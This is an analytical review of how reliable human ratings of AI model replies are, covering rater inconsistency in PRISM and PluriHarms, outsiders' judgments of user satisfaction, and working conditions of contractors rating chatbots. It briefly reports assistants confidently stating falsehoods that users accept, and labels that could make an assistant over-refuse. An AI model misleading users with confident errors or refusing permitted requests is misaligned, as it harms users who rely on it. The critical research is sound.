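They chose 15 points because it was roughly one standard deviation of the score changes within each rater, but ordinary noise will often reach a threshold that low. If the differences between a rater's repeated scores are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15, about 32% of pairs will differ by at least 15 points. That could happen if each score were typically off by only 11 points. A 15-point gap therefore doesn't show that a rater has no preference, although a 90-point gap is much harder to explain as noise.

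The PRISM figures can't all come from the same 683 pairs. An average gap of 23.7 points would require the 136 inconsistent pairs to be almost 60 points apart on average, even if every other pair were just under 15 points apart. A robustness check in the paper's appendix, using the same similarity threshold, finds 43,933 similar pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median of 56.4% and the average gap of 23.7 points fit this larger set much better.

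Many pairs in the larger set are probably different answers to the same question. PRISM participants saw up to four models' answers to each opening message, and four answers make six pairs. Across 8,011 conversations, that would produce up to 48,066 pairs with identical prompts. A participant who gave one model's answer an 80 and another's a 40 was doing what the task required. The claim that a typical PRISM rater contradicted themselves on more than half of similar pairs is therefore weak evidence that raters' preferences are unstable.

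The same problem affects the 136 inconsistent pairs. All but one had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater was scoring two different answers and may have had a good reason to rate them differently.

### Identical answers with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at the inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. There were 44 such cases, with gaps of 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. They classified each case by judging the content, the quality of the answer and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

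| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | a greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | the neutral answer about Kanye scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | an answer that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | agreement with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of cases that the researchers selected because the scores differed, so it is not the rate of non-attitudes among all PRISM ratings, or even among repeated ratings. Finding the share of repeated ratings that were unstable would also require counting the identical answers that received similar scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that, because of how they selected cases, they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent responses.

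Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, but some of the identical answers may have appeared side by side. On each turn after the first, PRISM showed two answers from the chosen model, and a model can easily give the same reply twice to "thank you". If a participant scored two identical replies 100 and 50 on the same screen, their opinion probably didn't change. The three greetings can't all have appeared together, because no turn showed more than two answers from the same model.

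A score of exactly 50 appears in four of the nine PRISM cases that the paper uses as examples, including the greeting. Participants could not see the number, so they would seldom land on exactly 50 by moving the slider. If the slider started in the middle, some of these scores may come from people who rated one answer and left the other slider alone. That would be a fault in the form, which an employer could fix by requiring people to move every slider.

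The classification also relies heavily on content. Ghafouri and colleagues report that all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar messages were classified as non-attitudes, but they had used generic content as one of the signs of a non-attitude, so a strong association was likely. A careless rater could give a greeting the same pattern of scores as someone with no opinion about it.

### Seven pairs of harmful requests

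The 673 observations in the PluriHarms analysis come from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Having that many raters makes the estimates for those pairs more precise, but it does not show how raters would respond to other requests.

In four of the seven pairs, the researchers expected different scores. For example, they thought a request for a story with graphic animal cruelty should score higher than a request for a milder version. Under the rules in the appendix, raters scored the expected request clearly higher in about 106 cases. These cases still count towards the 240 inconsistencies, because the basic rule counts any gap of at least 15 points.

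Under the researchers' stricter rules, 78 of the 673 observations (11.6%) are strongly inconsistent. In 31 of these, the rater scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher than the other. In the remaining 47, the rater's scores differed by more than 30 points between requests that the researchers considered equivalent.

| Requests considered equivalent | Average scores | Gap of more than 30 points |
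|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% of raters |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Both reactor requests were about how to manipulate the reactor's boron levels with its protections disabled, but the first mentioned ignoring alarms and the second mentioned maximising power output. One rater gave one request 100 and the other 0. Raters as a group considered the first more harmful by about 15 points. This group difference could be an effect of wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues interpret it, or many raters without technical knowledge may have thought the second described a less dangerous procedure.

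The app requests provide better evidence that individual ratings are unstable. The average scores were nearly the same, yet more than a fifth of raters saw a large difference, and they can't all have seen it in the same direction. But even these requests were not quite equivalent, since one specified that the researcher would not exploit the weaknesses and the other asked for detailed steps. In another pair, the study's researchers had treated a stated wish to avoid harm as a reason for a lower score.

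Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that one person decided which requests were equivalent and which should score higher. They also had people rate reworded items in a survey, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of harmful requests, so it adds little evidence.

### Consistency near the ends of the scale

The Goldman Sachs requests had the most consistent scores, perhaps because almost everyone considered them harmless. On a scale from 0 to 100, a score near either end can't move much further toward that end. If someone's first score is 6, for example, their second can be at most 6 points lower. Scores that average 50 can have a standard deviation of up to 50, but the maximum is 30 for an average of 90 and 14 for an average of 98.

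This limit matters for another of Ghafouri and colleagues' findings, that consistent raters judge requests to be more harmful. They did not use repeated questions to measure consistency here. Instead, they grouped requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

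A ratio near 1 means scores within a theme are about as spread out as scores for unrelated requests. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, so their scores varied less within themes than chance would predict. Raters with lower ratios tended to give higher scores, with a correlation of −0.65. Those below the median ratio gave scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it.

Part of this relationship could arise because strict raters reach the top of the scale. In the example below, two raters see the same ten requests, five of them from one theme. The strict rater scores each request 40 points higher than the lenient rater does, up to the maximum of 100.

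| | Five requests from the theme | Five other requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.27 |
| Strict rater | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.04 |

Neither rater ever contradicts themselves. The strict rater looks seven times as consistent as the other only because four of the scores are at the top of the scale. Dividing by the rater's own usual variance does not correct this, because the upper limit reduces the spread of the theme's scores much more than that of the other scores.

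The lenient rater's scores are also more useful in this example because they distinguish five requests from one another, while the strict rater's scores only sort them into two groups. Li and colleagues generated versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, from harmless to extreme, then selected mostly from the middle. A careful rater should therefore give a range of scores within a theme, but the ratio counts that range as inconsistency.

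It is unclear how much of the real correlation comes from this limit. Li and colleagues included three plainly harmful requests as a check, and even these averaged 92 out of 100, so many raters had some room left. If lack of room explains the pattern, raters with very low averages should also look unusually consistent. A better test would repeat the same requests and compare only scores from the middle of the scale.

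### The 18.6% of labels that changed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that, for 18.6% of requests, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. To get a verdict, they repeatedly drew five raters and counted a score above the midpoint of 50 as "harmful". They compared the verdicts of all the raters with those of the more consistent half and those of the less consistent half.

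The appendix lists 17 changed verdicts for the more consistent half of the raters, or 11.3% of the 150 requests, and 11 for the less consistent half. The headline figure may combine the two, which total 28, or 18.7%, although only the 17 changes result from removing inconsistent raters. The headline figure would also roughly match 17 changes if the analysis covered only about 91 requests.

A related claim that filtering shifts average ratings by 13.2 points probably overstates the change by a factor of two. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points.

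Some verdicts would change if the researchers removed half the raters at random. Suppose 52 out of 100 raters consider a request harmful. The majority in a random half of those raters will reach the opposite verdict roughly a quarter of the time. PluriHarms contains many such cases, because Li and colleagues chose requests that they expected people to disagree about. To show that inconsistency matters, the researchers would need to compare their 17 changes with the number that occur when half the raters are removed at random.

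A developer could not tell which verdict was right even if the change were larger. If a low ratio is partly a sign of a strict rater, filtering by this ratio makes the labels stricter, and an assistant trained on them might refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters would improve a reward model.

### Whether inattention explains the contradictions

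Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the simpler explanation that scores are inconsistent because raters sometimes stop paying attention. They report that the inconsistencies remain among raters who passed attention checks and gave sensible scores to clear-cut requests. They add that the inconsistencies vary with wording and type of content, which would be surprising if raters were just disengaged.

The PluriHarms ratings did not come from people who were careless throughout. The study included three attention checks that told participants to give a score within a certain range, and Li and colleagues excluded the 8 of 108 participants who failed any of them. Ratings averaged 6.6 for the plainly harmless requests and 92 for the plainly harmful ones.

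Passing all three checks does not rule out occasional lapses. A rater who ignores 10% of items at random, and fails every check they ignore, would still pass all three 73% of the time, but 19% of their pairs would contain at least one careless score. Such lapses could account for many of the large gaps between scores for equivalent requests, which made up 16.7% of observations. Lapses can also vary with content, because people may read a greeting less carefully than a question about abortion.

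Li and colleagues provide evidence that the scores contain more than noise. They asked GPT-4.1, a language model, to predict how individual raters would score new requests. Its predictions were off by an average of 26.3 points with no examples, 25.4 with examples of averaged ratings, and 19.3 with examples from the same rater. Something about each person's ratings must therefore carry over from one request to another, perhaps their values or just their habits with the slider, such as a preference for round numbers or high scores.

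### Repeating questions deliberately

Researchers can learn more by planning repeated questions than by searching for near-duplicates afterwards. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters are less likely to remember their first answer. Repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating job at $0.50 per rating would add $250 to the $5,000 cost.

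They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. That is enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary raters. A rater who contradicts themselves on 20% of items in the long run will usually do so on 5% to 35% of a set of 20.

The choice of which items to repeat affects what an employer can learn. If a worker's scores are steady when one answer is plainly better but vary when two answers are close, the worker is probably reading carefully and has no strong preference in the close cases. If the scores vary equally in both cases, carelessness or a confusing form is more likely. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest an "unsure" option, so that workers can say they have no preference and the employer doesn't have to infer it from contradictory scores.

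## Judging another person's satisfaction with an assistant

Even a rater with a steady opinion of a conversation can be wrong about how satisfied the user was. Satisfaction ratings often come from people who only read the conversation afterwards. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), for example, a language model scored programmers' satisfaction with an assistant from 1 to 5, and the researchers reviewed its scores by hand. They agreed with the model in more than 87% of cases, but both the researchers and the model were estimating the programmers' satisfaction from the outside.

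### Calls to a bus information line

Yang, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Collection of User Judgments on Spoken Dialog System with Crowdsourcing*, made an early attempt to have crowd-workers rate conversations with a spoken assistant. The assistant, Let's Go, gave callers bus times in Pittsburgh when nobody was staffing the customer service line. For $0.05 per call, workers on Mechanical Turk read a transcript and answered five questions:

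1. Do you understand what the caller wanted?
2. Did the system provide it?
3. Did the system work the way you expected?
4. Is this a good system overall?
5. Which category of success or failure does the call belong to?

The fifth question originally had three categories, but workers disagreed about them and complained that nobody had defined a completed task. The researchers switched to seven categories, which separate, for example, failures caused by the system from those caused by the caller.

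The team rejected work that took less than 15 seconds, and the work of anyone who gave identical answers to many calls. Answers to the second and fifth questions had to be consistent. The fifth answer also had to match an automatic classification, which looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the system's side of the call. When an answer failed these tests, a team member read the call and approved the answer if the case was ambiguous. The team approved 8,394 of the 11,000 ratings by about 700 workers.

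The approved ratings broadly matched the automatic classification, which Yang and colleagues treat as partial evidence that the workers were reliable. However, matching the classification was one of the conditions for approval, so some of the agreement results from the approval checks.

A separate test of agreement is better evidence, because the researchers accepted every rating in it. Three groups of 16 workers each rated 30 calls. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Workers agreed fairly well on what had happened in a call, but much less on how good the system was. Kappa was above 0.6 for the category of success and above 0.4 for whether the system provided what the caller wanted, but below 0.3 for whether the system worked as expected and for its overall quality.

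Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the workers were not the system's real users and may not have known what those users needed. One caller hung up midway, and some workers rated the call a success because the system would have finished the task if the caller had stayed on the line. The caller may have hung up in frustration or because the bus had arrived, and the transcript doesn't show which.

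The transcript could also mislead workers, because speech recognition software had transcribed the callers' words. If the software got the name of a stop wrong and the system gave times for that wrong stop, the call could look successful in the transcript. All 16 workers in a group might then agree that the caller got the right information.

### Amazon's satisfaction predictor

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, can ask users directly whether they are satisfied. *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (Park, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) combines users' answers with labels from trained annotators because neither source is complete.

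Annotators read a request and Alexa's response, then score the user's satisfaction according to written guidelines. They can do this for any kind of request, but they don't fully know the user's goal or situation. Amazon also can't pay for enough labels to cover the tens of thousands of add-on services ("skills") that other companies have built for Alexa.

Users know whether they got what they wanted, so Alexa sometimes asks, "Did I answer your question?" Asking too often would annoy people, and it would be awkward to ask those who have just interrupted Alexa or told it to stop, who are often the dissatisfied users. In the experiment, Alexa asked about only 43 types of request, in 0.01% of live traffic.

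Park and colleagues trained two models of the same design, one on users' "yes" and "no" answers and the other on annotators' labels. They used 80% of the 1.3 million pieces of feedback and 500,000 labels they had collected. The models process the words of the request and response, details such as the time and the skill involved, and the surrounding conversation, where a user may have rephrased a failed request. Each model outputs the probability that the user was dissatisfied. The researchers removed Alexa's question and the user's reply from the input so the feedback model couldn't see the answer it had to predict.

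For each request, the combined system uses the first of these that is available:

1. the user's own "yes" or "no"
2. the feedback model's prediction, if the model covers that type of request and is confident enough
3. the annotation model's prediction.

The table shows how well the system identified dissatisfied users.

| | Annotation model alone | With users' answers added | With the feedback model too |
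|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its "dissatisfied" verdicts that were correct | 77.2% | 77.2% | 80.6% |
| Share of dissatisfied users it found | 46.6% | 46.6% | 59.9% |

The paper's headline gains of 4.4% and 28.7% are relative to the annotation model's scores, and amount to about 3 and 13 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement came from the feedback model, because direct answers were too rare to add much. The full system still missed two in five dissatisfied users.

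The researchers took the ground truth for this test from users' answers where Alexa could ask for feedback, and from annotators' labels elsewhere. The feedback model therefore had an advantage on the part of the test that used users' answers, since that was the kind of answer it had learned to predict. The test is a fair way to show that annotators' labels are an incomplete substitute for users' answers, but it can't show how well the system recognises the feelings of people who interrupted Alexa, because annotators supplied the "correct" answers for them.

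On 4,729 requests that users had answered with "yes" or "no", annotators gave the same verdict as the user 97.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79. If users and annotators recorded dissatisfaction equally often, these figures imply that each group did so for about 6.6% of requests, and that annotators recognised about 80% of the cases in which users said "no".

This is the most favourable result for outside raters among the direct comparisons here. It covers simple requests, such as asking when the rain will stop in New York, and an outsider can easily judge the answers. Park and colleagues do not state whether annotators could see the user's reply to Alexa's question. Seeing it would have made their task much easier. They warn that agreement may be high partly because the sample leaves out users who interrupted.

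### Who gives feedback

More than a third of the users in that comparison did not say "yes" or "no". Their most common response was silence, and the researchers conclude that most silent users were satisfied. Other ways of asking leave out different people, so two feedback systems can give opposite impressions of the same assistant.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If the assistant asks a question aloud, half of the dissatisfied users interrupt and don't hear it, and everyone else answers honestly. If the assistant has feedback buttons instead, 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users click them.

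| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Answers to the spoken question | 800 | 100 | 11% |
| Button clicks | 8 | 10 | 56% |

Real users click feedback buttons about this rarely. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a programming assistant, for nine weeks. They clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of about 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in only 2% of conversations.

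Users who click feedback buttons are unlikely to be typical. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) notes that satisfied and dissatisfied users click them more often than neutral ones do. Actively asking for feedback brings in some neutral users but annoys others, which creates a different bias. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, also warns that very good and very bad conversations may be over-represented in thumbs data. The researchers therefore use the data to follow changes over time and advise against comparing its absolute rates with those of ordinary traffic. Those changes are informative only if the same sorts of people keep clicking.

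The design of a feedback button affects which problems users report through it. In tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs buttons to report unhelpful answers. Some who wanted to report a potentially harmful answer or a technical fault looked for another route, especially if they thought the thumbs were just a vote. A satisfaction estimator trained on thumbs ratings might therefore have many more examples of unhelpful answers than of potentially harmful ones.

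In principle, researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to people who seldom respond, but only if they know how the chance of responding depends on satisfaction. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) tests such a correction on simulated users, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. In its data, 62.5% of answers are good, but only 14% of the feedback would be positive if the ten-to-one ratio applied throughout. The ratio is an assumption of the simulation, and a developer who has only the clicks can't measure it.

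Users also reveal their satisfaction in what they write next. These messages cover many more turns than feedback buttons do, but they have a similar bias. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that later messages often contained negative feedback but seldom positive feedback. Users have more reason to write again after a wrong answer than after a good one.

### Ratings with and without the user's next message

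A user's next message can still help an outside rater understand that user. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how much it changes ratings in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*. They used 100 exchanges from ReDial, a collection of conversations about film recommendations. One version of the task showed raters the user's request and the reply, and the other also showed the user's next message.

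The raters were 84 Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $0.40 per task, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. They scored four qualities from 0 to 100:

- relevance: how well the reply addresses the request
- usefulness: its practical value to this user
- interestingness: how engaging it is
- explanation quality: how clearly it justifies the recommendation.

Three workers scored each exchange on each quality. Two experts also rated how satisfied the user was. In the table, the first number in each pair is for workers who did not see the next message, and the second is for workers who did.

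| | Median score | Agreement between workers (kappa) | Correlation with experts' satisfaction rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71, 65 | 0.70, 0.57 | 0.56, 0.51 |
| Usefulness | 70, 56 | 0.59, 0.56 | 0.55, 0.66 |
| Interestingness | 37, 50 | 0.28, 0.22 | 0.31, 0.39 |
| Explanation quality | 25, 22 | 0.24, 0.28 | 0.44, 0.42 |

Seeing the next message significantly lowered workers' average score for usefulness and raised it for interestingness, but did not significantly change their average scores for relevance or explanation quality. For GPT-3.5, the detailed results show significant changes in interestingness and explanation quality but not in usefulness. The abstract instead lists interestingness and relevance as the qualities on which the model responded to feedback, so it is unclear whether seeing the next message affected the model's relevance scores.

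The usefulness scores changed because a user's reply can show that a relevant suggestion was of no use. For example, someone asks for a light but thought-provoking film, gets a suitable suggestion, and writes, "I have already watched that." Without such a reply, workers had little to distinguish the two qualities, and they scored usefulness much as they scored relevance.

This problem did not show up in the agreement between workers. Their kappa for usefulness was slightly higher without the message, even though they knew less about the user and their ratings were further from the experts'. Workers who make the same error, such as wrongly assuming that the user hasn't seen the film, still agree with each other.

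Siro and colleagues argue that the message improves agreement when a request is vague or complicated, but their evidence is weak. They split the exchanges at the median level of disagreement. Of the exchanges with high disagreement when raters didn't see the message, about 36% to 52%, depending on the quality being rated, had low disagreement when raters did see it. If they used a separate median for each version, about half would move from high to low by chance even if the message had no effect.

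The experts were also reading other people's conversations, so the results show that workers moved closer to expert readers, but perhaps not to the users. Some of the rise in correlation from 0.55 to 0.66 may also be chance, since the sample was 100 exchanges.

Showing workers the user's next message does not improve every rating. Some workers rated irrelevant suggestions as highly relevant because the user had accepted them. Others ignored the user's reaction, and one called a film useful because many people seemed to like it. Workers should see the next message when they rate usefulness, but hiding it may give better ratings of relevance.

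### Users' own ratings compared with outsiders' ratings

More recent studies compare outside ratings with those of the people in the conversation. Wang and colleagues built a satisfaction estimator that uses a summary of each user's earlier ratings. They tested it on 6,474 replies that 90 people had rated in their own conversations, which were in Chinese and involved planning trips, meals, gifts and courses of study. The participants were paid for each conversation, so they were not quite ordinary users, but they were rating their own satisfaction.

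| Method of predicting the user's rating | Correlation with the rating | F1 for finding dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| Language model applying general standards | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| The same user's ratings of similar earlier replies | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Language model with a summary of the user's history | 0.36 | 0.37 |

F1 combines the share of "dissatisfied" verdicts that are correct with the share of dissatisfied users who are identified, and its maximum is 1. The ranges in the first row cover five ways of instructing the model.

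A correlation of 0.21 means that the general standards accounted for about 4% of the variation in users' ratings. Copying the user's earlier ratings did better, probably in part because some people give higher scores than others whatever they read. That habit has little to do with the quality of a reply. The summary was more useful for finding dissatisfied users, which suggests that it also captured what each person wanted.

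Every method that used a language model used a fairly small one. A stronger model with the same kind of summary reached a correlation of 0.42 on 20 of the users. The study also did not test human outsiders, who might have judged better than the models.

In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026), outside human reviewers and language models rated single replies to messages from young people who care for a relative or someone else. They favoured a system called Carebot. Caregivers who talked to the systems about their own situations rated Carebot no higher overall, and more often found its replies too practical.

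The researchers suggest three reasons for the difference. A system can answer one message well and still handle a whole conversation badly. The main model judge had also written the text used to train Carebot, so it may have favoured its own style. A reader may see empathy in a reply that doesn't comfort the person receiving it. The outsiders and the caregivers rated different material, so the researchers can't tell how much each reason contributed.

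In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a language model played the user of an assistant that operates a computer, and rated the results against a full description of that user's needs. Two human annotators and another model, acting as a judge, rated the same results as outside observers. The annotators agreed more with the judge (kappas of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user, but the simulated user's ratings were better at separating successful results from failures. Choosing between the two automatic raters by their agreement with the annotators would therefore have favored the less accurate one.

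Outsiders can also agree closely about satisfaction without knowing whether the assistant did its job. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations between customer service assistants and simulated customers. The benchmark judged whether each task had succeeded mostly by checking whether the assistant had made the right changes to a database. The raters agreed closely (0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two raters), and two language models nearly reproduced their scores. But 23 of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfying had failed (57.5%), almost the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%).

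With only 40 conversations, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 71%. But across all 150, satisfaction and success were slightly negatively correlated, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely. The customers were simulated, so the experiment can't show what real ones would have felt. A real customer might also have been content until a promised refund failed to arrive.

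Raters missed failed tasks partly because of limits on what they could see. In the study's larger set of about 3,700 conversations, 40.2% of tasks failed. For a model judge given only the conversation, 32.7% of satisfied verdicts were for failed tasks. For a judge also given the customer's goal and the assistant's actions, the share was 20%. The two judges also had different instructions, which may explain part of the gap.

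### Errors that users miss

Users are poor judges of some things too. Someone who believes a false date from the assistant may leave satisfied, while an outside rater who looks it up can find the mistake. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations and found that in 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) defines two such failures. In the "Confidence Trap", the assistant confidently states something false and the user accepts it. In the "Walkaway", the user leaves without getting what they needed and doesn't complain. A satisfaction estimator that relies on complaints would miss both. A rating from the user, if they gave one, could reveal a walkaway, but a user in a confidence trap might sincerely give full marks.

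The 79% figure depends on an outside judgement of what counts as a failure, which can be wrong. Someone who asks for ten restaurants and leaves after reading about three may have found a good one. Still, the pattern may persist in newer models. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the original replies from 2024-era models with ones from three newer models, failures became much rarer, but most remained invisible.

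Users' scores can also be too generous. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an automatic interviewer questioned people about a conversation they had just had with an assistant. Their ratings of the assistant were higher than their comments suggested, and the two correlated only weakly. A program scored the comments, so some of the mismatch may come from scoring errors.

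Another advantage of outside raters is that the same person can score every assistant under the same instructions, and so apply one standard to all of them. If strict users choose one assistant and lenient users choose another, the difference in average user satisfaction partly reflects how strict the users are.

However, applying one standard is difficult when the instructions ask about satisfaction. In the customer service experiment, Bodhwani and colleagues gave their simulated customers different personalities, and a single model judge's ratings varied with the customer's manner. Assistants succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical customers, but the judge, which saw only the conversations, scored the two groups 1.2 points apart on a 7-point scale.

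Employers can avoid some of these problems by asking outsiders and users different questions. A patient who asks an assistant about a drug can report whether the reply was clear and addressed their worry, and a pharmacist can check the dose. If the patient gives the reply a 5 and the pharmacist gives it a 1, an average of 3 would hide that the patient may be about to take the wrong dose.

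## Contractors who rate chatbots for AI companies

AI companies also pay outsiders to judge how well an assistant has served someone else. OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies, as Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* for the technology news site 404 Media. He drew on leaked instruction guides, other internal documents, and conversations with someone who works on the project.

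### Project Lily

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's request, sometimes with the whole conversation. The dashboard doesn't show the username but may include a summary of the user's past requests and where they live. The contractor writes down what the user seems to want, then critiques several replies from ChatGPT and rates them from 1 to 7. One contractor said the pay was more than $50 an hour, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.

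This task avoids some of the weaknesses of earlier rating studies. The employer can tell from the written summary whether a contractor misunderstood the request, and the user's history gives the contractor background that outside raters usually lack. A dinner suggestion is easier to judge if the rater knows the user is vegetarian. But the user takes no part in the rating, so nobody confirms that the contractor understood them.

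Contractors also have to apply OpenAI's style rules, marking replies down for flattery, too many emojis and claims to human experience. Tom's Hardware explains in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* that ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but not that it likes to cook a dish a certain way "as a chef". A user who enjoys compliments might give a flattering reply a 7 where the contractor gives it a 3. OpenAI has good reasons to discourage flattery, but the contractor's rating measures how well the reply follows company policy rather than how satisfied the user would be.

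One of the guides lists accuracy among the qualities of an excellent reply, but contractors flag only obvious mistakes and don't otherwise grade factual accuracy. A reply with a plausible but false date could therefore get a high score. Other teams may check the facts, as Tom's Hardware suggests, but a reward model that matches these ratings may still be unable to distinguish true answers from false ones.

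The same contractor said that the guidelines change frequently and have sometimes contradicted each other. Suppose a reply with two emojis deserves a 6 under the March guide and a 4 under the April guide. A contractor who follows both guides will look unreliable, and a reward model trained on both months' ratings will learn from two standards. An employer can avoid this by recording which version of the guide applied to each rating.

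OpenAI told 404 Media that it filters out personal information before contractors see a conversation, but acknowledged that the filter can miss some details. It later pointed to a page on its website about human review. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers.

In other projects, raters also write the questions. On Outlier, a platform run by the data company Scale AI, workers compare answers from two models and explain which is better. In La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, a Spanish mathematician says he often has to write a question for which at least one of the two answers contains an error. Such questions help developers find weaknesses, but they are not a fair sample of what users ask, so a reward model's accuracy on them may be quite different from its accuracy in ordinary use.

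### Time limits and unclear standards

The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents included people who evaluate chatbots, rate search results and moderate content. The two groups published the results in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the union announced that September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

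| Subject | Workers' answers |
|---|---|
| Standards for remaining in good standing | completely clear 14%, somewhat unclear 50%, very unclear 36% |
| Training | highly effective 15%, moderately effective 49%, not effective 36% |
| Tasks without adequate training | several times a day 20%, several times a week 26%, at least once a month 37%, never 13% |

According to the report's summary, 87% of workers regularly get tasks they are not adequately trained for. That figure appears to include everyone who did not answer "never". Only 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

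For 69% of workers, tasks have an expected completion time, and more than half of these workers said it is often too short for accurate work. A third skip tasks or pass them on every week for this reason. Skipping is better than guessing, but it may leave long answers mainly to the people most willing to rush.

TechEquity and AWU-CWA, which organised the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, have an interest in its results. They state on the survey's page that they want to inform policy and support organisations "working to build worker power". They recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, where people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The percentages describe these 160 respondents and could be well above the rates among all raters.

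The evidence about unpaid overruns comes from interviews, so it doesn't measure how common such overruns are. A rater at Telus, a contractor firm, said that checking a video might take ten minutes but the employer would pay for only five. A former Outlier worker said that some tasks expire at the time limit and pay nothing, even after an hour's work.

A limit on paid time can undo the advantage of hourly pay. Other Telus workers reported earning $14 an hour, so a task with five paid minutes would earn them $1.17. Someone who spends ten minutes on it still gets $1.17, or $7 an hour. That worker has the same reason to hurry as someone paid a fixed fee per task, unlike the hourly-paid fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Expiring tasks add even more pressure, because a careful worker who runs out of time earns nothing but would have earned the full amount by guessing in the last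 minute.

Press reports from 2026 describe similar conditions. A communications specialist told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that her client had sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. She also said that the grading standards kept changing and that team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) cites interviews by the journalist Josh Dzieza with more than 30 workers, nearly all of whom described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. Journalists don't interview random samples either, but these accounts come from people at several firms, so one bad employer can't explain them all.

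Project Lily's $50 an hour is well above the median wage of $15 in the union survey. Infobae reports that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States but up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Scale AI and other defendants have agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but deny breaking the law. The settlement was awaiting final approval on 17 November 2026.

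### Pressure to agree

In a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, described how deadlines and meetings affected their judgements. Casilli (2025) reproduces the investigation in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater had 30 minutes per task at first and 15 minutes six months later. In those 15 minutes she had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes longer.

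When two raters disagreed, they met to settle on an answer. One worker said that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their rating. Suppose one rater gives a reply a 5, the other gives it a 2, and both record a 5 after the meeting. The final data show perfect agreement, but the second rater's 5 is not an independent judgment. If the 2 was right, both final ratings are now wrong. Discussion can also correct mistakes, such as when one rater has found a source that the other missed. Employers could keep the ratings from before the meeting and use those to calculate reliability.

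Several raters also had to judge subjects they didn't understand. One received questions about astrophysics and mathematics, and another had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer. In December 2024, Google stopped allowing contractors who worked on its Gemini assistant to skip questions for lack of expertise. It told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Those notes are useful only if the people who train or test models on the ratings consider them.

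Google replied that the ratings are one of many sources it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that they do not directly affect its algorithms or models. That would limit the harm a bad rating could do during training, but it would not make the rating a better measurement.

### Contractors who use AI or choose badly on purpose

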